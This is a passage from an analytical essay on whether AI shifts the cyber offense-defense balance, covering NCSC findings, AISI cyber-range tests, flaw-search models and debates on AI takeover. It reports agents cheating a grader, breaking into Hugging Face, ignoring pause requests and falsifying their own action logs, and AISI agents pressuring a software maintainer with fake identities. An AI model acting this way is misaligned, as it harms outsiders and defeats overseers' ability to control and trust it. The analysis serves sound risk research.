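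The same exhaustiveness makes the agents noisy. An agent that tries everything generates a lot of traffic and interacts with whatever it finds, whereas a human intruder who wants to stay hidden touches as little as possible. Defenders can watch for rapid retries and unusual numbers of requests, and can limit how many requests an account may make. The NCSC warned that defenders may lose this advantage if the makers of future frameworks prioritize stealth. Agents may also seem noisier than they are, because the NCSC learns of incidents that somebody has detected and its sample would miss a quiet agent.

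Its most reassuring claim is that good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it reports. Agents were getting in through passwords that programmers had accidentally published with their code, systems with factory-set passwords or none at all, badly configured services, and poorly protected interfaces between programs. An organization can fix all of these without using AI or knowing who might attack it, and the fixes are the same whether the intruder is a person or a machine.

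But many British businesses neglect these basics, as the previous section showed, and had mostly escaped the consequences. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The dental practice can still stop most of these attacks by following the basics, but neglecting them has become more dangerous.

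### Tests on simulated networks

Real attackers mostly seem to use cheap models on old weaknesses, so their attacks are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. Researchers can measure that directly on networks they have built. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model has to break in on its own, completing many steps in sequence and recovering when one fails.

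Until April 2026, no publicly released model had completed AISI's test range The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed a range that simulates an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on that range, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

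The Last Ones had a route in that its designers planted for the model to find, whereas real networks aren't built to be solvable. AISI's next big test, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

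AISI expected Zero Energy to last for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

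The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50 and involved no human help. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This goes beyond the attacks the NCSC had described a week earlier, in which agents ran standard programs against familiar weaknesses.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is slightly less conclusive than it sounds, because a model with a true success rate of 80 percent would do the same about 7 percent of the time (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07). A more important limitation is that all twelve runs were against the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not what share of well-defended companies it could break into.

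Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions also favored the models in several ways. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching and responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or stayed in the network. A configuration mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so in effect they began as intruders with a foothold, although they had no login details. AISI also tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which are meant to make them refuse or limit such work.

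Other conditions made the task harder or had an unclear effect on its difficulty. The models had no internet access. AISI had allowed it in an earlier test, in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

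Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware instead of a simulated company, again with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor the model Irregular compared it with solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day they appeared, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). It warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization (quoted in KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect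 such attacks. Detection helps a company whose security staff can respond within the roughly 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. The dental practice has no security staff, so if the agents start on a Friday evening, they can finish before anyone comes in on Monday.

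## Whether an AI system adds anything to a human with the same tools

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company without help, but a person had to start each run. Someone who accepts the human-attacker version of the equal-tools argument can grant that result and reply that the danger is a person with GPT-6.2 Astra. On this view, the model's victims would be no worse off if it attacked without anyone's orders than if a person had ordered the attack.

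### Two baselines, two answers

Whether an AI system adds anything to a human with the same tools is a question of marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply that idea to the intentional misuse of open-weight models. They compare these models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They ask anyone who alleges a marginal risk to name the threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without the models, show how much risk the models add, consider how easily new defenses could counter that added risk, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven studies they checked did not fully cover these steps.

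In a February 2024 trial analysis of automated searches for software flaws, researchers judged that open models added little, because attackers had used automated tools for years and there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models. Such evidence has since emerged from campaigns like Cairn. The researchers also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't shift the balance much.

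Kapoor and colleagues note that the baseline can be the world as it is or a hypothetical one. Whether an AI system adds anything can depend on which baseline is used. In the invented dental example, a human without AI breaches two practices a year, and a human directing an agent breaches 40. If an AI system acting alone would also breach 40, it is 20 times as dangerous as the unaided human but no more dangerous than the human with an agent.

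Comparing the AI system with a human who has an agent is a fair test of ability, but an equally capable AI system can still add harm. If both attack, and they hit different practices, there are 80 breaches instead of 40. The AI system adds no harm only if its attacks replace human ones or hit victims whom humans would have hit anyway.

The framework can't settle this question because it covers intentional misuse, which doesn't include an attack that nobody ordered. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave out scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

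### One attack and ten thousand

A human could also have carried out most AI intrusions so far. The agents that the NCSC studied, for instance, ran ordinary security tools. But a human who could carry out any one attack in a campaign might still be unable to carry out all of them.

Suppose agents break into 10,000 companies in one week, and each break-in takes 23 hours, as a typical success did in the Cairn campaign. That is 230,000 hours of work, or 125 years for one person. Doing it by hand in the same week would take 5,750 skilled intruders working 40 hours each.

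Timing also affects how much each victim loses. Suppose the firms that repair hacked networks can handle 200 victims a week. Ten thousand break-ins spread over ten years come to about 19 a week, and everyone gets help immediately. If they all happen in the same week, the last victims wait almost a year. Enough attempts at the same time therefore also raise the average loss. Early victims of a slow campaign can also warn the others, who then have time to patch.

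All this makes an AI attacker much more dangerous than an unaided human, but not necessarily more dangerous than a human directing AI, who can also start 10,000 agents. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that AI systems should be compared with humans who have such tools, because "human-level" ability rises as people's tools improve. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human in 2015, but hardly faster than a human with an image generator in late 2022.

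Grace lists advantages that an agent might still have over a person who uses AI as a tool: the ability may not exist in tool form, the agent can fit every step to the final goal, and it saves the time a person takes to pick up the tool. She expects the time saved to matter for short, fast tasks but very little for big decisions. The Cairn attacker handed whole jobs to agents, and so gave up hardly any of these advantages. The human-attacker version therefore seems close to right as a claim about ability, and closer than it was in 2022. Whatever a self-directed AI system adds must come from something other than ability, such as which targets it attacks and what can stop it.

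### The incidents of summer 2026

The best evidence about self-directed attacks comes from two tests that went wrong. One led to the Hugging Face break-in in July, and OpenAI afterwards let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

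Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the automatic grader to check their method. According to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), agents most often joined the attack to learn how the grader worked. The grader did not check their method, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

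Later that month AISI had an incident of its own. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

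Models from two developers have attacked outsiders whom no human chose. Neither attack was fully unprompted, since people had asked for hacking and removed safeguards. AISI had also misconfigured a number of runs, which made the task seem impossible within its intended limits, though in some runs agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real, and it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Schneier calls this kind of behavior "genie behavior". The term fits both cases, since the genie in the stories grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

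OpenAI later measured how often its models attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. But the number of attacks also depends on how much people use the models. If the rate fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, a million such tasks would still result in 1,000 attacks.

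### How a self-directed attacker differs

A skilled person with the same models could probably have broken into Hugging Face. But no criminal would have done it to find clues about a test grader, so this attack added to the ones humans were already making.

Having little money also protects small targets less when an attacker wants something else. The July agents valued victims that might improve their chance of passing a test, so a dental practice with little money could have been worth attacking if its server held a useful file. But the agents misbehaved under unusual conditions, whereas criminals have a motive every day, and people still direct nearly all the known attacks by AI agents.

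An AI system with such a goal doesn't need to turn access into money, so a shortage of money mules wouldn't hold it back. It does need computing power, but in July OpenAI was paying for that and had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, far more than the Cairn attacker ran. An AI system that goes astray inside a large developer can therefore start with more copies than most criminals could afford, though a government could match it. Outside the developer's systems, it would have to steal computing power or get the money to pay for it, as human criminals do.

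Coordination is harder for people than for AI agents. A gang has to recruit accomplices, pay them and trust them not to talk. The July agents had separate tasks, but more than 50 were using their main message board within a few hours of its first message. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent joined in. The agents also ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way, and some refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". A human operator could have arranged this cooperation, and Cairn's agents share a board by design, but the July agents cooperated without anyone arranging it.

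The threat of prison deters some people but not AI systems. The closest equivalent for an AI system is that its developer might notice, shut it down and retrain it. Grace says that even very bad people mostly behave well because it is in their interest, and she expects incentives to restrain more capable beings less well. The July agents responded to the possibility of a failing grade by trying to hide the evidence. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of those records. They were trying to fool the grader, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

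A self-directed AI system may be easier to stop than one used by a criminal, because the developer can switch it off while it runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI began to do this on the day its security staff were alerted, whereas the Cairn attacker had no wish to stop. But a developer can only step in if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI had not applied its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, to these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of its monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

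### Whether many AI systems could defeat everyone else

A larger dispute concerns AI systems that are far more numerous and work against humanity as a whole. The equal-tools argument appears here as the "balance of power" objection that no single actor can bring down civilization if many companies and governments have AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would coordinate to do so. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more servers and find ways to run still more copies.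 People could try to switch them off, but by then some copies might have human allies or servers in secret locations.

Karnofsky thinks the balance-of-power objection is reasonable against many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the conflict is then between all AI systems and all humans. The equal-tools argument assumes that each AI system is on the side of whoever runs it, and Karnofsky replies that it may not be. Suppose that one company's AI turns hostile with 100 million copies, and rival companies run 200 million. The defenders outnumber the attackers two to one if the rivals' copies serve their owners, but if those copies join the attack, humans face 300 million copies with none on their side.

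Grace doubts that such a coalition would form. AI systems might have many different goals, such as directing traffic or making Walmart profitable, and might pursue them without trying to control everything else. Seizing power is also an inefficient way to achieve most goals. Grace would like romance, for example, but doesn't think taking over the universe is the best way to get it.

Grace also argues that humans owe their power to society more than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. AI systems may have no wages, property or legal rights, and the proceeds of their work would go to their owners. Even so, she expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans and thinks enough of them probably could take over. She concludes that the danger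 is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

The point about society is stronger against stories of one brilliant machine than against Karnofsky, since several hundred million copies could form a society of their own. Grace's doubts about goals are a more serious objection to his argument, because he assumed hostile coordination and did not try to show that it would arise. The July incident gives some support to both Karnofsky and Grace. Agents with separate tasks formed a common project without being told to, and OpenAI says that some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That looks like a small version of what Karnofsky fears, but the project never became more than an attempt to pass a test, which is closer to the limited goals that Grace describes.

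### Whose side the defenders' AI would take

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that defenses could hold even against a hostile AI much more capable than any human. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which such an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He mainly objects that the attacker in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by then, he writes, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

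Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every airborne disease that now exists, even measles. He also expects computer security to favor defenders in the long run. Defenses needn't be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

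He names three preconditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To meet the third, he wants people to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that nobody in the scenario has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski argued that AI systems would develop the defensive technology, and that the best of them would be allied with the attacker. Those systems could fail to produce a crucial defense, or produce a poor one. Demski doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

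Tom Davidson replied that people might notice this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could retrain it. Kokotajlo thought that people would never agree on what such an omission meant. The AI could conspicuously fund many good projects and leave out only those that would stop it.

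The participants also disagreed about whether hostile AI systems would stay allied. Lukas Finnveden expected several of them to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by changing sides. If there were three systems, an equal split would give each a third of everything, while humanity might offer one of them 80 percent to help defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans would have no way to enforce the deal or check that the AI meant to keep it. Finnveden accepted that an alliance among the AI systems wasn't certain, but thought humanity was unlikely to make a credible offer that large.

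Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that slower progress would leave more time for defenses and that a trustworthy rival AI could block any particular attack. He feared that even a rival six months behind would lose. Davidson thought a six-month gap would not matter much, because a takeover would take years, and so would building new physical defenses.

All these positions depend on what goals AI systems have. Karnofsky's conclusion requires most of the capable ones to prefer working with each other to working with humans, though their goals needn't be identical. Buterin's argument requires some systems nearly as strong as the leader to be reliably on the defenders' side. Grace's more hopeful outcomes require goals that are varied, modest or close enough to human goals that AI systems don't form a coalition against humans. The version with human attackers assumes the most, because it treats AI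 systems as having no goals except those of the people who use them.

Evidence on this is limited. Two different OpenAI models cooperated in July. AISI found that one of its agents had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents used. In both cases the agents had the same kind of task, so they could have helped each other without sharing any goal that conflicts with human interests.

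Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had far too many records to read in six days, so they had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, with most of the analysis. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

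## Whether equal gains for attack and defense cancel out

Equal gains for attackers and defenders don't generally cancel out, even if every AI system serves its owner and both sides have the same system and use it equally well. This contradicts the third premise of the defender version of the equal-tools argument, that under these conditions the gains cancel out and the threat stays the same. The standard model of this question predicts that equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, so the same AI can make one program safer and another more dangerous.

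### The balance as a function of effort

Scholars of war often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition implicitly assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. If that were true, equal growth in attack and defense spending would cancel out by definition.

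Their counterexample is a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall achieves little, because the attacker goes around the end of it, and a complete wall is much more than twice as good. So they replace the fixed ratio with a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

expected success = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests, in money, effort or capability. One way to describe the balance is then to keep A and D equal and see how well the attacker does as both grow. Another, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call the ratio-for-success, fixes the success that the attacker wants, S*, and compares the defender's investment with the least that the attacker can spend to get it:

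R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger R means an easier attack. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs only $250,000, R is 4. Because R depends on D, the balance can change just because both sides increase their effort. In the model, an AI tool that finds ten times as many flaws per dollar has the same effect as ten times the effort.

Their model of computer attacks concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the software. If the software has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

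F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects about 1 zero-day when each side finds 1 flaw, 9 when each finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. The number then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100.

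The ratio-for-success, R, rises and falls in the same way. An attacker who wants one zero-day needs about 1 unit of effort against a defender who has spent 1, so R is about 1. Against a defender who has spent 50, the attacker needs 2, and R is 25. Against a defender who has spent 99, the attacker needs 100, and R is back to about 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender lacks, which they call gap exploitation. Once the defender has found nearly every flaw, few gaps remain however hard the attacker searches, which they call defensive saturation. A ground invasion follows the same pattern in their model, since a defending army leaves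 gaps in the front when it is small and fills them as it grows.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later, but because defenders are slow to adopt AI. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker gains first even if neither side is slow to adopt it.

Some contests never reach the second stage. Suppose each missile that a ship fires has an 80 percent chance of stopping one incoming missile. If the ship fires ten missiles at ten incoming ones, two get through on average. If it fires a hundred at a hundred, twenty do. The ship can't fire enough missiles to cover the whole sky, so equal growth always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for later work, but it may be closer to this case than to the search for flaws. If a mail filter stops 99 percent of phishing messages and the attacker sends ten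 times as many, then ten times as many get through, even if the filter has grown enough to check them all.

### A system with 100 flaws

An attacker may need only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one matters as well as the average number. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The probability is the same for both because they have the same AI. The attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it with probability p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 is

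1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100

| Chance that a side finds a given flaw (p) | Average number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The averages agree with Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. If AI raises p from 1 to 99 percent, the gains cancel out exactly. If it raises p from 1 to 50 percent, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 63 percent to near certainty. Raising p further to 90 percent removes almost two thirds of the attacker's secret flaws, but the attacker needs only one and is still nearly certain to have it. Starting from 1 percent, the defender is better off only once p passes 99 percent.

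Real software has many attackers, which changes the result in the defender's favor when everyone finds most of the flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender and 100 attackers search it separately. If each finds 1 percent of the flaws, the attackers together hold about 63 that the defender has missed. If each finds 99 percent, they hold about one, because the defender has missed only one. Many attackers with good tools are therefore a serious problem for software that nobody has searched much, but they add little to the threat from a single attacker when the software's maker has found nearly every flaw.

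### Whether the flaws run out

The lower half of the table applies only if searching can exhaust the stock of flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 flaws. If there are 100 in total, the attacker can expect 25 of its 50 to be ones the defender missed. If there are a million, the attacker can expect the defender to have missed nearly all 50. With an endless supply, more searching on both sides helps only the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2005 argument by Eric Rescorla that real software is like this, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as a defender. The best study available to them supported this but did not settle it.

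Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes the opposite view in *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 helped it find and fix 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a later version. An elite human researcher could have found any of them. Mozilla argues that there is a limit to how obscure Firefox's flaws can be, because people designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about it. "The defects are finite," it concludes, and defenders can now find them all.

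Mozilla's numbers don't yet show that the supply of flaws is running out. The stronger model found twelve times as many as the weaker one, as one would expect if the earlier search had barely reduced the supply. If the next, still stronger model found very few, that would be better evidence that the supply is running out. CNAS calls the supply in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" as long as people build software the way they do now. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks the supply is probably finite, but that people discover flaws at a rate that makes it look infinite. Both wrote before any model had searched on this scale.

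The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about a fifth of all flaws, which puts the total at about 500. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate would be too low if both teams used the same model, because they would tend to find the same flaws.

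A related dispute is whether the side that spends more will win. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that it will. On AISI's test range The Last Ones, each attempt by Mythos had a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge), or about $12,500, and the models were still making progress at that budget. Breunig infers from this that a defender has to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that by July several more models had completed the range and that more tokens still led to more progress.

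But the range measures how far an agent gets through an attack on a network, which is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in a program. antirez, who created the Redis database, objects that repeated searches of the same code eventually have no new paths to explore. After that, he argues, the model's intelligence is the limit and spending more doesn't help. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when several small errors combine. Weak models he tested on it sometimes flagged one of the errors but never identified how the errors fit together.

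If antirez is right, equal tools are good for defenders, because two sides with the same model will reach the same limit and find much the same bugs. But if one side had a weaker model, it could not make up the difference by spending more, so unequal tools would be worse than Breunig's view implies.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker and the defender search for flaws independently, and note that this may become less true with automation. Two copies of a program probably find more of the same flaws than two people do. That favors the defender, who can patch whatever both have found. If the copies always found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would never have one that the defender had missed.

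Partial overlap helps the defender much less. Suppose each side finds half of the 100 flaws, and that for 90 of them either both sides find the flaw or neither does. Each side finds or misses the other 10 independently, so the attacker still has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75^10) of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. Even if 99 of the 100 were shared in this way, the chance would be 25 percent. Real overlap is hard to predict because runs of a single model take different paths through the code.

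Lohn makes the same point with a very unequal contest. A superior defending agent finds and blocks a million ways into a system, while an inferior attacking agent finds a thousand. If the defender has found everything the attacker finds, the attacker can't get in. But if both draw at random from a common pool, the attacker needs only one way in that the defender missed. If the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of the pool, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.999^1000), even though it found only a thousandth as many ways in.

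### More code to defend

The model also holds the number of flaws fixed, but programmers and their AI tools keep adding code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defense would win decisively if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. Lohn expects AI to produce more software and more complex software, some of it hard for people to understand. Lohn also expects AI to add AI components that attackers can deceive.

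Suppose a system grows tenfold and has 1,000 flaws instead of 100. A defender who finds 99 percent of them now misses about ten, and an equally equipped attacker almost certainly finds at least one of those. Both sides' tools would have to find 99.9 percent of the flaws to bring the attacker's chance back down to 63 percent. Mozilla is optimistic, but it warns in a footnote that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, and that flaws might then increase faster than anyone's ability to find them.

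AI could also reduce the number of flaws. Lohn mentions agents that clean up large amounts of old code, languages that rule out some common errors, and programs mathematically proven to be secure. AI that runs on a device could need fewer network connections, which would leave less to defend. Murphy and Stone accept that security proofs may help some well-equipped companies, but think they have little relevance to most firms.

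AI is therefore unlikely to shift the balance between attack and defense in the same direction for all software. Firefox has a skilled security team and early access to strong models, and may be approaching the point where more searching helps the defender. Attackers and defenders have probably barely searched the booking software used by 4,000 dental practices. If the same model raises p for that software from nearly zero to 30 percent for both sides, the software becomes much easier to attack.

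### What still favors the defender

A patch protects every user who installs it, which alone is no advantage because an exploit works against every user who hasn't. But defenders can pool their money openly. If each of the 4,000 dental practices paid $100, the software company could spend $400,000 on a search. Criminals can share discoveries too, but Lohn notes that defenders read the same forums and learn from them. Breunig similarly argues that companies that depend on the same open-source code can together spend more on securing it than any one of them could spend on replacing it. He adds that attackers will also spend more on widely used code, because breaking it is worth more.

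An intruder also has to get through several steps without being caught. Lohn's examples are getting past a firewall, installing software without alerting the antivirus program, and sending data out without setting off an alarm. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole intrusion has a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). If AI monitoring lowers the chance at each step to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 3 percent. So although attackers are often said to need only one success, the defender may need only one detection during an intrusion. AI can weaken this protection by speeding up the attacker, which leaves less time to respond to an alarm. An attacker with a 3 percent chance who tries a thousand companies would still succeed at about 30.

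Layers in the software have a similar effect. Firefox runs each website in a restricted compartment, so an attacker typically needs one flaw in the code that displays the page and another to escape the compartment. Suppose each layer has 100 flaws and both sides find 99.9 percent of them. The attacker has about a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw the defender missed in any one layer, but less than a 1 percent chance of finding one in both. If both sides find only half the flaws, the second layer makes almost no difference, because the attacker is nearly certain to have a flaw in each. Some systems, such as the dental practice's booking page, have no second layer in practice. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, exposed private data directly because the affected servers were open to the public and held many people's information.

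Even with identical models, the defender may get better results by giving its model more information. *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), a Fortune commentary from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argues that AI currently favors defenders because they know their own code, logs and history. If this lets the defender find 99 percent of the 100 flaws while the attacker finds 50 percent, the attacker's chance of having a usable one falls from 63 to 39 percent. The advantage is smaller for open-source code, which attackers can also read, and it isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the hacking team at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his staff took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and defended it.

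Defenders can also run as large a model as they can afford alongside the systems they protect. An intruder must either use the computing power available inside the network or send data out to a larger model, and defenders may notice either. This advantage applies only after a break-in, since an attacker can use any model to search a copy of public software for flaws outside the defender's network.

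### What still favors the attacker

In its September 2025 report, CNAS thought that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but that the cost of running the best models could reverse this. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, while a powerful AI model costs money every time it runs, so a defender's bill grows with its attack surface.

For example, suppose a company has 1,000 different systems and a thorough search of one costs $12,500, the price of a Mythos attempt in AISI's test. The company would have to pay $12.5 million to search them all, but an attacker can choose one and search it just as thoroughly for $12,500. With the attacker's budget, the company could spend only $12.50 on each system, so this is another case of gap exploitation, even though both sides have equal tools and money.

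The argument fits targeted attacks better than scaled ones. An attacker who wants to search all 1,000 systems would pay as much as the company, and CNAS expects the problem to matter most with motivated, well-resourced attackers. CNAS also says the price of a given level of ability falls at least tenfold each year, so the same $12.5 million search might cost $1.25 million a year later. But the newest models remain expensive and do better the longer they run, so a defender who needs the best available protection everywhere would keep paying high prices.

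Equally reliable tools can also be less useful to defenders than to attackers. A mistake by an attacker's agent usually wastes one attempt, but a hospital's agent may shut down a working system. CNAS adds that an attacker could trick an automated defense into locking out the people it protects.

Some flaws remain even after defenders find them. Lohn gives the example of flaws in computer chips, which may have no easy patch or only one that slows the machine down. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on the defender winning wherever both sides have found the same flaw. If the defender can't fix the flaws it finds, better searching by both sides gives the attacker more ways in, while the defender only learns that the flaws exist.

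Lohn collected nine standard arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and concluded that AI would strengthen some on each side. His institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks defenders could gain more from AI if they keep up with new discoveries and use their power to slow intruders down, but calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says the balance may change in ways that are significant and hard to measure.

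### The claim that the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok has argued from history that new technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance, and that this is a reason to doubt that AI could defeat humanity by inventing new weapons. His evidence includes a graph of the share of people killed in wars, which shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. He suggests this is because inventors of a powerful weapon have to expect rivals to copy it, so they have a strong reason to develop a defense.

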